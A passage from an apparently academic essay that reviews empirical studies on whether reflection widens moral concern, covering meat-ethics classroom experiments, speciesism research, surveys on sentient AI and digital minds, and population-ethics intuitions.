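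The charity groups served as a comparison, but their answers also bear on the prediction. Students who had read Singer's argument against luxuries were no more likely to condemn luxurious spending than students who had read about meat. They were also less inclined to say they planned to avoid it, averaging −0.33 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 0.04 for the meat readers. The researchers suggest that the challenge may have provoked a backlash, or that Singer's readers had a clearer idea of what they would be giving up, since he counts $200 a month on restaurant meals as a luxury. The researchers did not measure how much the students gave to charity. Still, of the two arguments taught in the same class format, only the one for the smaller sacrifice changed students' opinions.

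### Argument or footage?

The optional video in the first experiment contained footage of factory farms, and a third of the meat groups reported watching all of it. If the footage caused the change, the experiment would provide little evidence about the effect of reflection. In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) therefore varied who saw the video. All 730 students in their main analysis read Rachels's article. About half then watched the 11-minute video in class and discussed the topic for the remaining 39 minutes. The others discussed it for the full 50 minutes, and their teaching assistants tried to keep the discussion unemotional. Most of the assistants were not vegetarians this time.

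The share of students who agreed that eating factory-farmed animals is unethical rose from 37% before the class to 54% after it. The film made no detectable difference. After the class, 51% of students who had seen it agreed, compared with 56% of those who had not. Students could also pledge anonymously to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours, and 36% of those in the film groups pledged, compared with 41% of the others.

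The receipts are harder to interpret. The table gives the share of purchases that contained meat, before and after the class, in both experiments.

| Experiment | Group | All purchases | Purchases of $4.99 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Charity class | 27.9% → 28.7% | 51.6% → 51.9% |
| 2020 | Meat class, film optional | 28.1% → 24.8% | 51.6% → 45.3% |
| 2023 | No class | 30.7% → 30.4% | 52.0% → 53.0% |
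| 2023 | Meat class without film | 29.8% → 25.1% | 50.0% → 46.8% |
| 2023 | Meat class with film | 29.6% → 20.9% | 51.4% → 36.7% |

Students who saw the film seem to have cut back more. Among those who didn't, the fall in meat purchases was barely significant for all purchases and not significant for the larger ones. But only 113 of the 730 students had used their cards at the restaurants studied, so a few people's habits could have influenced these figures. When the researchers allowed for differences between individual students, the odds that a purchase contained meat were 32% lower with the film and 23% lower without it, a gap that chance could easily produce. Reading and discussion were enough to change students' opinions, and probably enough to change what they bought. It is uncertain whether the film adds to the effect on purchases.

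But along with arguments, the reading and discussion gave students facts about farming and exposed them to their classmates' views. The share of students who pledged ranged from 5% in one discussion group to 79% in another. One assistant reported that a student stood up and announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others. Students whose assistant admitted to being vegetarian were also more likely to pledge (31%) than those whose assistant admitted to eating meat (20%).

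It is also unclear whether the students who bought less meat were those whose moral views had changed. In the first experiment, the correlation between thinking factory-farmed meat unethical and buying meat was only −0.13. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that some students may have begun to act on a belief they already held. Others may have learned something about how pigs live that made an existing belief apply to the meat they ate. Someone who always thought it wrong to cause severe suffering for a trivial benefit could give up bacon without becoming less partial to humans.

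Students also read only one side of the debate, though their teaching assistants raised objections in class. The researchers chose the topic partly because philosophers who write about it mostly agree that the typical North American should eat less factory-farmed meat, so good reasoning should push students in one direction. Philosophers do not mostly agree about impartial welfarism, and a class that gave its critics equal time might have no net effect.

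### Appeals to climate and health

People can also decide to eat less meat for reasons unrelated to animals. Jalil, Tasoff and Vargas Bustamante (2023), in *Low-cost climate-change informational intervention reduces meat consumption among students for 3 years*, followed 213 students at a college in Los Angeles. About half attended a 50-minute talk, with 25 minutes on how meat affects the climate and 20 on how it affects health. The talk ended with an appeal to eat less meat for the sake of the climate.

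Compared with a control group, students who attended the talk became 5.6 percentage points less likely to choose a meal containing meat, averaged over three years. Their choices of poultry and fish fell by 3.9 points and their choices of beef by 1.9, although the speaker had stressed that beef does more damage to the climate. The fall in beef was not statistically significant.

There is some doubt about how long the effect lasted. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe the first year's results as a drop from about 58% to 54%, then a slow return to roughly the original level. The later analysis by Jalil and colleagues compares the two groups while adjusting for the date and each student's habits, so it can detect a lasting difference even when all students' choices change over time.

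The students in the first classroom experiment reduced their meat purchases by 6.6 points relative to the charity groups. A talk about greenhouse gases and heart disease thus had an effect of similar size to a class about animal suffering, although the two figures are not strictly comparable, because one study counted main meals and the other counted anything that cost at least $4.99. A fall in meat eating is therefore weak evidence of what caused it.

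*Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem* (Green, Smith and Mathur, 2025) combined 41 randomized trials with about 87,000 participants, all of which measured what people ate at least a day after the intervention began. On average, consumption of meat and other animal products fell by 0.07 standard deviations. If half of all meals contained meat, an effect of that size would lower the share by about 3.5 percentage points. Appeals to animal welfare reduced consumption by an average of 0.03 standard deviations, compared with 0.09 for appeals to the environment and 0.08 for appeals to health.

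Researchers are more likely to publish successful trials, and when Green and colleagues corrected for this, the overall effect shrank to 0.01, which is indistinguishable from zero. The first classroom experiment had an effect of about 0.13 on the same scale. Either the class worked unusually well or its true effect is smaller than it appeared. A class might well work better than the typical appeal, because many of the trials tested leaflets, emails and short videos, which involve much less reflection than reading an article and arguing about it.

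The average also depends on which trials are included. When Green and colleagues added 22 studies that had narrowly missed their standards, the effect rose to 0.20. Two outside evaluators were critical of the analysis on the whole (Reinstein, Capitán and Jan 2025, *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*). One of them, Jan, objects that it unnecessarily excludes small studies, mishandles missing data and relies on a good deal of guesswork to calculate effect sizes.

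Hankins, Balhatchet and colleagues (2025), in *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption Across Two Universities*, compared environmental and ethical appeals. They offered 102 students a free formal dinner at the University of Cambridge for watching a video. About 20% of those who saw a video about the environmental or ethical problems with animal farming chose a plant-based meal, while nobody in the control group did. Neither video had a statistically significant effect on its own, though the environmental one came closer. The sample was too small to establish which appeal works better, but like the meta-analysis, the experiment gives no sign that concern for animals is the stronger motive.

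### A low bar

Even if people gave up meat purely out of concern for animals, they could still value animals far less than humans. Suppose a factory-farmed chicken suffers for 40 days and provides ten meals, so that each meal involves four days of suffering. Someone who gives a chicken's suffering 1% of the weight of a human's would count those four days as about one hour of human suffering. She might well think that is too much suffering for a slightly tastier lunch. She could be a committed vegetarian and still choose to save one human from a painful illness before 99 chickens with the same illness.

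People who reject factory farming do not need to be welfarists either. The philosophers whom Schwitzgebel and colleagues cite as favouring less factory-farmed meat include Singer, who is a utilitarian; Tom Regan, who defended animal rights; and Christine Korsgaard, who follows Kant. These three would disagree about whether to harm one being to benefit several others. A student persuaded by Rachels's article could adopt any of their views.

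The sacrifice is also small. Students who skip a burger can eat something else, and most of those in the experiments went on buying some meat. The prediction is about people who would let other beings have resources that humans could have used, and who would give those beings very good lives. Someone who feels strongly that she must not cause suffering may feel no duty to provide happiness. A fall in meat purchases is therefore consistent with the second claim, but it would be just as likely if reflection only made people a little less willing to be cruel.

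### How people rank species

A better test is whether people give a being less moral weight because of its species, which philosophers call speciesism. In *The moral standing of animals*, Caviola, Everett and Faber (2019) developed a questionnaire to measure it. They found that people differ widely in how speciesist they are, that the trait is stable, and that it predicts behavior. It also tends to accompany other prejudices. In further studies in the same paper, people valued members of some species less even after the researchers accounted for beliefs about their intelligence and sentience.

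The link between speciesism and other prejudices offers some support for the prediction. If careful thought tends to weaken racism, and speciesism has the same psychological roots, it might weaken speciesism too. But two attitudes can occur in the same people without responding to the same arguments. For example, a person may reject both racism and speciesism because she dislikes hierarchy, without having reasoned about either.

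Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) asked in *Humans first* why people give humans priority over animals. One possible explanation is that humans have greater mental capacities. An impartial welfarist could accept that reason if those capacities let humans gain or lose more welfare. But the researchers found that species membership itself plays a central role. Participants also thought that mental capacity mattered more for animals than for humans. They seem to think intelligence can raise an animal's moral standing, but that humans have full standing regardless of intelligence.

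Many participants thought that members of every species, not only humans, should put their own species first. Caviola and colleagues call this view species-relativism and distinguish it from the view, which some participants also held, that humans simply have greater value. Reflection could weaken the second view, because people who hold it have to say what makes humans more valuable and may find that they can't. An appeal to consistency gives species-relativists no reason to change their minds, because they already apply the same rule to everyone, as people do when they say that all parents should favour their own children.

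People's rules about harm also seem to depend on species. Nozick considered the idea that utilitarianism might be right for animals while humans have rights against being used for the greater good. Someone who held this view might kill a few deer to save a herd but would never kill a few people to save a crowd. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* reviews evidence showing that people do think humans deserve greater protection, even when the animal has higher cognitive capacities than the human. They extend this protection to humans who can't suffer and arguably have no interests left. A welfarist would find that puzzling, since a being without interests has no welfare to protect.

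People who treat animals as Nozick described allow trade-offs between animals because they give animals a lower status than humans, not because they partly accept impartial welfarism. If they came to regard animals and humans as equals, they could either give animals the same rights as humans or allow the same trade-offs between humans. Only the second option fits the prediction that reflection leads to impartial welfarism, and the studies of sacrificial dilemmas give little reason to expect reflective people to choose it.

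### From childhood to adulthood

Most research suggests that children are generally less speciesist than adults, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people's concern widened as they matured. *Choosing Not to Eat Meat*, a study of children who become vegetarians independently of their families, cites five papers in support of this finding, including one by Wilks and colleagues and one by McGuire and colleagues.

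Speciesism may not rise steadily with age. *Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age*, a study of about 200 people, found that adolescents were more speciesist than both children and adults, with no clear difference between adults and children. That last estimate was imprecise, so adults may still be somewhat more speciesist than children. The comparison also adjusted for whether people approved of eating animals. If children become more speciesist partly because they come to approve of eating meat, this adjustment would hide some of the change.

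Reflection is only one part of growing up. Adults know more than children about the differences between human and animal minds, and they have had more time to think about what those differences imply. They have also spent years in a society that eats animals, and learning that meat comes from pigs gives a child a motive to think less of pigs. In the same study, people who defended eating animals were considerably more speciesist than people who opposed it, though speciesism could make people comfortable with eating meat, or eating meat could make them speciesist.

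If adults favour humans mainly because it excuses their habits, idealized people might recognize the excuse and return to something like the child's view. But more reflection might leave the adult view in place if adults hold it because they have learned good reasons for it, or because attachment to other humans has become part of what they value. The age differences don't show which explanation is right, but they are evidence against the idea that concern for other species grows steadily with experience.

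The classroom experiments can't fill this gap, because the questionnaires asked about factory farming and not about how much animals matter compared with humans.

### Deliberation and the priority of humans

In the experiments reported in *Liking but devaluing animals*, Caviola and Capraro (2020) tested how ways of thinking affect speciesism by asking some participants to think emotionally and others deliberatively. Those who thought emotionally were more inclined to favour dogs over other animals, but less inclined to favour humans over animals.

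Caviola and Capraro's explanation is that people feel affection for animals in general and dogs in particular, but when they deliberate, they rely on their beliefs about moral status, ranking humans above animals and placing dogs, chimpanzees, elephants and pigs at roughly the same level. In support, they report that participants distinguished between animals by how likeable they were when thinking emotionally, and by moral status when thinking deliberatively.

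Deliberation thus seems to reduce partiality toward some animals over others while strengthening partiality toward humans. A person who notices that she loves dogs but eats pigs may conclude that the two deserve similar treatment, which is the kind of consistency Singer's argument relies on. But the same deliberation does not lead her to give animals the same moral standing as humans, and it appears to widen the gap. This is the most direct evidence on whether reflection weakens partiality toward humans, and it goes against the second claim.

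This evidence still comes from a short exercise. The researchers compared two instructions, so emotional thinking may have raised people's concern for animals even if deliberation did not lower it. Participants told to deliberate may also have fallen back on the ranking of species they learned growing up, just as people told to look for reasons in sacrificial dilemmas may fall back on familiar rules. People who spent weeks on the question and had to answer the best arguments on both sides might begin to doubt that ranking.

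Professional ethicists have spent much longer on these arguments, and they remain divided. Hopster (2019), in *The Speciesism Debate*, notes that not all of them regard favouring one's own species as a prejudice, and that a recent exchange between Singer and the philosopher Shelly Kagan could give the impression of a stalemate. Both know the arguments about as well as anyone does, so a little more reading is unlikely to resolve their disagreement.

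## How much weight people give to digital minds

Singer and Kagan disagree about how much a pig's suffering matters, but neither doubts that pigs suffer. With digital minds, people also disagree about whether there would be any suffering. This doubt does not count against the third of the five claims, that the wider concern extends to digital minds, because better evidence could remove the doubt.

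Whether anyone should build digital minds is a separate question. Someone might want to ban them because they care about them and expect their owners to treat them badly.

Pollsters often combine questions about digital minds with questions about other non-human entities. Verasight's *Seven in ten say animals, nature, or robots can experience feelings* (2026) reports that 68% of 1,000 American adults agreed that non-human entities such as animals, nature or robots experience feelings. Someone who had only animals in mind could agree, so the result doesn't show how many people think robots have feelings.

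### American opinion since 2021

The Sentience Institute, a US research organisation, has run the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey since 2021. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 3,500 American adults from 2021 and 2023. About one in five thought some AI systems were already sentient, meaning able to have good or bad experiences. Thirty-eight percent supported legal rights for sentient AI, and 69% supported a ban on developing it.

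The next wave was in late 2024. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, compare a sample that closely matched the US population with one from Prolific, a website where many researchers recruit participants. Of the 1,099 people in the closely matched sample, 17% believed that sentient AI already existed, 45% believed it did not, and 38% were unsure. In the same sample, 35% thought sentient AI was possible, 25% thought it was impossible, and the rest were unsure. Of those with an opinion, 66% supported a ban.

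In the institute's main survey waves, support for a ban rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. The 69% figure for 2023 comes from a supplementary survey, so it does not show that support fell the following year. According to Pauketat (2026), in *2025 End of Year Summary*, the institute ran another wave in 2025, but the trends it published in February 2026 ended with 2024, so the best figures on American opinion are nearly two years old.

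*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports much less support for a ban. In a May 2024 survey of 825 American adults, 31% agreed that governments should ban AI systems with subjective experience and 41% disagreed. Much of the difference from AIMS comes from method. Dreksler and colleagues recruited through Prolific, and support among AIMS respondents recruited there was 57%, not 66%. The AIMS researchers also leave out people with no opinion. If we count only the people in Dreksler's survey who took a side, support rises from 31% to 43%. These two adjustments shrink the gap from 35 points to 14, and differences in wording could account for the rest.

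People who want a ban may be worried mainly about humans. In the same survey, 59% of the public thought that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without it, and 14% disagreed. Dreksler and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the support for regulation comes from concern for humans and how much from concern for the AI systems. We could not infer from either motive how much weight people would give a digital mind that already existed.

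### Rights for an AI that can feel

In *Protecting sentient artificial intelligence*, Martínez and Winter (2021) asked 1,061 American adults how much the law should protect nine groups, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (as much as possible). One group was AI capable of feeling pleasure and pain, "assuming its existence". Participants also said whether each group included any "persons" and whether it should be able to bring lawsuits. The table shows seven of the groups.

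| Group | Desired legal protection | Includes persons | Should be able to sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans in the country | 93.7 | 90.7% | 90.6% |
| The environment | 84.8 | 54.0% | 60.5% |
| Non-human animals | 73.0 | 48.1% | 47.7% |
| Humans abroad | 67.8 | 80.2% | 71.3% |
| Humans living more than 100 years from now | 63.0 | 61.8% | 41.4% |
| Sentient AI | 50.0 | 33.4% | 34.9% |
| Corporations | 48.1 | 54.0% | 66.7% |

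These answers reflect more than concern for welfare. Participants wanted more protection for the environment, which includes rivers, than for animals or foreigners, and two-thirds would let corporations sue. A low score for sentient AI could therefore reflect views about what laws are for. Participants wanted AI to have about twice as much protection as they thought it had, but they rated sentient AI 23 points below animals, even though both can feel. Either they gave the AI's feelings less weight or they did not fully accept that it had any.

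Martínez and Winter also describe two surveys of law professors. In one, of 500 professors across the English-speaking world, just over a third saw a reasonable legal basis for letting sentient AI sue. That is close to the public's 35%, although the professors were interpreting existing law and the public was saying what the law should be. The professors also favoured less protection for sentient AI than for animals or the environment. In the other survey, of more than 500 professors at leading American law schools, about 6% thought that any artificially intelligent beings counted as persons under the law. But this question did not specify that the beings could feel, and a professor who says the law does not recognise AI as a person may still wish it did.

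In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, the public was more willing to give AI systems duties than rights. Respondents were asked about a system they were confident had subjective experience. A strong majority thought it should be accountable for its actions and treat others well, and more people agreed than disagreed that it should be respected and cared for like a pet. Support was lowest for autonomy, political rights such as voting, and rights to things such as energy and maintenance. People were largely divided over whether its welfare should be protected for its own sake, as impartial welfarism requires.

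The researchers also asked how confident people would need to be that a system had subjective experience before giving it at least some moral consideration. The median answer was 67%. Someone maximising expected welfare would have no such threshold, because she would treat a 10% chance of agony as a tenth as bad as certain agony. The difference may matter less for idealized people, who would presumably know more about which systems feel.

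### Doubt or substratism?

Substratism means giving a being less moral weight because it is digital rather than biological. Pauketat and Anthis (2022), in *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, surveyed 300 Americans and found that substratism was among the strongest predictors of how much consideration people gave AIs, along with positive emotions towards AIs, identifying as a science-fiction fan, and believing that technological objects have something like a soul. But people may score high on substratism because they think digital beings cannot feel, so a link between these scores and low concern does not show that they are prejudiced.

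A 2024 experiment came closer to separating the two. Researchers asked about 400 Americans to imagine digital humans, which are exact computer simulations of people's bodies and brains. They told participants that digital humans would have the same capacities for suffering and pleasure as biological humans. Participants rated digital humans and chimpanzees from 0 to 100, where 100 meant the same as a typical human. Each then discussed either digital humans or chimpanzees with the language model GPT-4o and could revise the ratings.

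| Being | Rating | Before the conversation | After the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | How bad it is to harm one | 83.9 | 87.6 |
| | Capacity to suffer | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| | Intelligence | 57.2 | 64.5 |
| Digital human | How bad it is to harm one | 44.4 | 56.9 |
| | Capacity to suffer | 53.7 | 63.7 |
| | Intelligence | 76.6 | 80.3 |

Anyone who accepted the description should have rated a digital human's capacity to suffer at 100. The average was 54, so many participants did not accept it. The low rating for harm therefore reflects both participants' doubt about whether digital humans would feel and how much weight they would give those feelings.

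The researchers concluded that doubt is the main reason people value digital humans less, though they called for more research to separate it from substratism. Their figures can be used to estimate roughly how much doubt explains. Before the conversation, people rated harming a digital human 39.5 points less bad than harming a chimpanzee, and rated digital humans 33.6 points less able to suffer. If people rated harm strictly in proportion to the capacity to suffer, doubt would explain 33.6 of the 39.5 points, or about 85%. But in the researchers' analysis, each extra point on the rating for capacity to suffer went with only 0.65 points on the rating for harm. At that rate, doubt would explain about 22 points, or 55%.

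Doubt about digital humans' capacity to suffer thus probably explains more than half of the gap, but leaves between 6 and 18 points unexplained. The rest could reflect substratism, affection for chimpanzees, or the thought that someone could restore a damaged simulation from a backup. The lower estimate of 55% may also be too low, because careless slider ratings would weaken the measured link between suffering and harm. A better test would look only at participants who rated a digital human's capacity to suffer at 100. If they still thought harming one was much less bad than harming a biological human, doubt could not be the reason.

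Other experiments also found strong doubt that AI systems could be conscious. *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* reports five experiments in which 3,455 participants imagined AI systems that nobody could distinguish from humans by their behaviour, appearance or functioning. On average, participants thought such systems were about as conscious as an ant, and far less conscious than a chimpanzee. They gave higher ratings when experts endorsed the system's consciousness or when the system was an exact copy of a human brain. A careful thinker should take both into account. But ratings also rose when participants formed an emotional connection with the system, which they could do whether or not it felt anything.

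Biology may also affect moral weight through beliefs about consciousness. Mazor, Risoli and colleagues, in *Behavioural Markers of Consciousness Shape Moral Status Judgments*, asked people which of two groups of imaginary aliens to save from a fire. In one case, the species differed only in that one had red blood and DNA with the same four bases as human DNA. The first participant chose between ten aliens of each species. If a participant saved the humanlike group, the other group had one more alien for the next participant; otherwise it had one fewer.

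If only numbers mattered, the second group should have stayed at about ten. After ten participants, it averaged 13.6, although it might have kept changing in a longer experiment. Participants also rated the humanlike aliens about ten points more conscious on a 100-point scale. Mazor and colleagues conclude from three experiments with 652 adults that beliefs about consciousness partly explain why biological similarity to humans matters to people. People may also have some direct preference for beings made like themselves.

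Choices between groups are also a better measure of moral weight than ratings on a slider. Someone who really thought that harming a chimpanzee was 84% as bad as harming a human would save six chimpanzees over five humans. Evidence that people prioritize humans over animals suggests that few would. The average rating for digital humans would likewise imply saving three of them over one biological human, but the researchers did not give participants that choice.

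People might doubt that digital minds can feel partly because the doubt is convenient. Caviola, Sebo and Birch (2025), in *What will society think about AI consciousness?*, argue from how people view animal consciousness that psychological, social and economic factors shape views of AI consciousness. Pauketat and Anthis cite research linking the denial of animal sentience to eating meat. People who depended on digital workers would have a similar motive to believe that the workers felt nothing. If that motive shaped their beliefs, better evidence alone might not change their minds, though idealized people should be less prone to such self-serving beliefs.

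### Four exchanges with GPT-4o

The conversations in the 2024 experiment suggest that people's views of digital minds change easily. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to persuade participants that harming the being under discussion was as bad as harming a human. Participants first explained their rating in writing, then read and answered four passages in which the model responded to what they had written. Afterwards, participants who had discussed digital humans rated harming one 12.5 points higher than before. The rise for chimpanzees was 3.7 points, but their ratings had started much closer to 100.

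The researchers thought that much of the change came from reduced doubt about the capacity to suffer, and most of the participants' messages were about that capacity. To test this, they estimated how much of the effect on harm ratings came from changes in ratings of the capacity to suffer. The published estimate is 5.92 points for chimpanzees and 0.60 for digital humans. At face value, reduced doubt would explain only about a twentieth of the 12.5-point rise for digital humans.

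But the researchers probably switched the two estimates. A 5.92-point effect for chimpanzees would be larger than the whole rise in their harm rating, and their rating for the capacity to suffer rose by only 2.7 points. For digital humans, that rating rose by 10 points. If each of those points adds 0.65 points to the harm rating, the total effect is 6.5 points, which is close to 5.92. If the researchers did switch the figures, reduced doubt about whether digital humans can suffer explains nearly half of the rise in their harm rating, which broadly agrees with the comparison between digital humans and chimpanzees. Even then, participants who moved one slider may have moved the other just to be consistent.

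Some of the rise is probably a demand effect. Participants had just read several passages arguing for one answer when the researchers showed them their original ratings and invited them to revise them, so they could easily guess which change would please the researchers. The researchers compared participants who had discussed digital humans with those who had discussed chimpanzees. This controls for any general tendency to give higher ratings the second time, but not for pressure to agree with an argument someone has just heard. The researchers accepted that demand effects probably explain some or much of the result, and planned to question the same people again about a month later to see whether the change had lasted.

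Even sincere changes of mind would be evidence of persuasion rather than reflection, because participants heard only one side, from a skilled advocate. If GPT-4o had argued that digital humans don't matter, ratings might have fallen by as much as they rose. Someone reflecting well would look for the best arguments on both sides and check whether her new view still seemed right in light of them.

Participants' opinions of the conversation suggest that the arguments were not the only influence on their views. Their harm ratings rose by about 3.1 points more for each extra point they gave the model, on a seven-point scale, for raising considerations they had not thought of. The figure was higher for how well they thought the model understood them (3.7) and how respectful they found it (4.2). Unlike new considerations, courtesy is not a good reason to change one's mind. However, people who had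 changed their minds may have judged the model more kindly as a result.

Views that shift this much in one short conversation are probably not firmly held, and most people have probably never had to think about digital humans. The low initial ratings are therefore weak evidence against the third claim, and the increase is weak evidence for it, because the next conversation could undo it.

### Which AIs people care about

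A digital copy of a human is probably one of the easiest digital minds to care about. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024) reports a conjoint experiment on what makes people care about other kinds. In a conjoint experiment, researchers vary many features of the options at once and use people's choices to estimate how much each feature matters.

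The 1,163 American participants each saw 13 pairs of AIs and chose which AI in each pair it was more wrong to harm. The researchers picked seven of 11 features at random for each person, then randomly varied how much of each feature every AI had. The table shows how each feature changed an AI's chance of being chosen. Unless it states another comparison, each row compares having the feature "to a great extent" with not having it at all.

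| Feature | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgements | +23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | +22.1 |
| Recognises emotions | +18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | +17.6 |
| Has a humanlike body (compared with no body) | +15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage | +12.2 |
| Communicates in human language | +11.3 |
| Acts without human control | +10.6 |
| Runs a complex program | +9.1 |
| Is highly intelligent (compared with somewhat) | +8.4 |
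| Has a robot-like body (compared with no body) | +6.6 |
| Exists for entertainment (compared with companionship) | −11.5 |

Expressing emotions and avoiding damage are possible signs that an AI has welfare to protect. The feature with the largest effect on how much moral consideration people give an AI, acting on moral judgements, has more to do with how the AI treats others. An impartial welfarist would say that pain is just as bad for a selfish being as for a kind one. Ladak and colleagues suggest that because people often see AIs as threatening, they may give the greatest consideration only to AIs with good intentions.

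Another explanation is that participants took moral judgement and cooperation as signs of a richer mind. The researchers described what the AIs did rather than what they felt, because some people think AIs could never feel anything, so the experiment can't show whether participants cared about good behaviour in itself or about the feelings they inferred from it. It also measures only relative concern, because participants had to choose one AI even if they thought it hardly mattered what happened to either.

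Super-beneficiaries might have few of these features. The tiny or pleasure-filled minds that Shulman and Bostrom describe might have no bodies, never speak to anyone and make no moral judgements. People who cared deeply about a friendly robot might feel nothing for them. The third claim holds only if reflection replaces these sympathies with concern for welfare wherever it occurs.

### Experts and reflective people

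AI researchers do not seem to give digital minds more weight than the public does, even though they know more about AI. Dreksler and colleagues put the same questions to the public and to 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The researchers were more open to the possibility of AI systems with subjective experience. Their median probability that no such system will ever exist was 10%, compared with 25% among the public. But they were no more inclined to protect the welfare of such systems for its own sake, and fewer of them supported granting the systems rights to things such as energy and maintenance (35%, compared with 49% of the public).

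The public was also more likely than AI researchers to agree that developers should never choose to build such systems (41% versus 17%). Researchers may know more about the risks, but many of them also make their living from AI. Only about 6% of those invited took part, but the invitation did not mention subjective experience, so people should not have joined because of a special interest in the topic.

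For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) consulted people who had thought more about the topic. Their 67 participants included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, seven professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The median participant gave a 50% chance that digital minds would exist by 2050. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who consider digital minds especially likely or important.

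The participants also forecast public opinion ten years after the creation of the first digital mind. The median forecast was that 50% of citizens would support basic protection from harm for digital minds and 30% would support further civil rights. These forecasts are no higher than the support people already express in surveys, where 38% of Americans favoured legal rights for sentient AI. But citizens in the forecast would have to decide whether real systems were sentient, and perhaps give something up to protect them, whereas survey respondents only have to imagine a sentient AI.

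Most of the experts did not expect super-beneficiaries, which the survey defined as having more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare, to contribute much to total welfare in those ten years. They were therefore mostly predicting how people would treat digital minds with less extreme capacities for welfare. They also expected the public to greatly underestimate how much welfare digital minds could have. These predictions about other people don't show how much weight the experts themselves would give a digital mind, and the PhilPapers Survey did not ask philosophers that either.

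Nobody seems to have measured whether more reflective people give digital minds more weight once they accept that those minds feel. The closest available evidence provides little support for the idea that they do. Pauketat and Anthis measured openness to experience and a tendency to think abstractly, and neither was among the strongest predictors of concern for AIs. In the 2024 AIMS survey, the Prolific sample showed less moral concern for AIs than the more representative sample, even though it was more educated (51% had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 39%) and had more experience with AI. Education is probably not the reason, since the demographic differences that Pauketat and colleagues examined explained only about 4% of the gap.

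## Would people give up humanity's share to digital minds?

Even if reflection persuaded everyone that a digital mind's pain is as bad as a human's, people might still refuse to give digital minds the resources that humans live on. Many people already accept that a stranger's child matters as much as their own, but few conclude that they should give the stranger their house.

The fourth claim is that people's concern for digital minds persists even when humans lose by it and the minds that would benefit do not yet exist. Each condition gives people a different reason to refuse. One person may think he has a right to keep what he owns, no matter how much good it would do elsewhere. Another may be willing to share equally with every digital mind that exists but see no reason to create more. For the prediction to hold, both would have to change their minds.

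### Three ways to judge a replacement

Population ethics is the study of how to compare outcomes that contain different numbers of beings. Derek Parfit gave the field its present form in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A future is better on the total view if it contains more welfare altogether, and on the average view if it contains more welfare per being. A third view counts only people who already exist.

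Suppose 1,000 people are alive now. If humanity continues, they and 9,000 people born later will each have a life worth 50 units of welfare. In a sudden replacement, digital minds take most of the resources at once, and each living person gets only 10 units. In a gradual replacement, each living person still gets 50 units, but digital minds take the place of later generations.

| Future | Total welfare | Average welfare | Welfare of people alive now |
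|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity continues | 500,000 | 50 | 50,000 |
| Sudden replacement by 100,000 minds at 90 units each | 9,010,000 | 89.2 | 10,000 |
| Gradual replacement by 100,000 minds at 90 units each | 9,050,000 | 89.6 | 50,000 |
| Sudden replacement by 1,000,000 minds at 20 units each | 20,010,000 | 20.0 | 10,000 |

The total view favours the million modest minds. The average view ranks them last and prefers either replacement by very happy minds to humanity continuing. Someone who counts only existing people would reject both sudden replacements but would be indifferent between gradual replacement and human survival. She could object to gradual replacement only if the living would suffer from knowing that humanity was ending, or if their welfare included getting what they want and they wanted grandchildren. Protecting living people is therefore a different aim from preserving humanity,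 and people may care about one without the other.

### Creating happy beings

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments, with 5,776 Americans, on what ordinary people think about such comparisons. In one, 157 participants imagined a world of a million people whose lives were neither good nor bad. They rated how adding one person would change the world, on a scale where 4 meant no change and 7 meant much better. The average rating was 5.1 for adding an extremely happy person and 3.1 for adding an extremely unhappy one.

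Participants thus thought that adding a happy person improved the world about as much as adding an unhappy person made it worse. They did not share Narveson's view that making happy people is neutral. A second experiment, with 369 people, had the same result, although participants saw more value in adding a happy person to an empty world (5.6) than to one that already held ten billion people (4.7). If these answers are typical, the fact that digital minds don't exist yet may weaken the prediction less than many philosophers would expect.

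But people can think a world would be better without being willing to bring it about. In another experiment, participants considered a world where some people felt as if they were falling in love and the rest felt as if they were being tortured. They judged that about 75% would have to be happy, or three happy people for each unhappy one, for it to be better that the world existed than that it didn't. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* reports that people on average wanted about 100 happy lives for each unhappy one before they would press a button to create a new world.

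This caution comes partly from imagining suffering as more intense than happiness. When Caviola and colleagues told participants that both were mild and equally intense, the share of happy people they required fell to about 62%, and the most common answer was 51%. Digital minds that could not suffer would avoid the remaining objection, if people trusted the designers to have made them that way.

Participants also cared about average welfare. They clearly preferred a population of 4,000 people at happiness level 60 to one of 6,000 people at level 40, though total happiness was the same in both. They slightly preferred a billion happy people to ten billion equally happy ones, and the median ideal size for a happy civilization was 1.5 million. The researchers had told them there would be no overcrowding or shortage of resources, but some mentioned overcrowding anyway.

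These preferences count against a future of countless minds with barely pleasant lives, but not against replacing humans with super-beneficiaries, because replacing humans with much happier beings raises average happiness as well as the total. Someone with typical intuitions about populations might therefore reject the last future in the table and still rate the two with very happy digital minds above the human one.

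### What reflection changed

In two of the experiments, the researchers told some participants to follow their gut reaction and others to think "long and hard". The first involved 461 people, who chose between civilizations that were either all happy or all unhappy. In the happy version, one civilization always had 1,000 people at level 100, the greatest happiness imaginable. The table shows how participants rated each alternative to it. Ratings above 4 favour the larger population.

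| Larger population | Told to use intuition | Told to reflect |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at level 90 | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 people at level 70 | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 people at level 50 | 2.71 | 3.28 |
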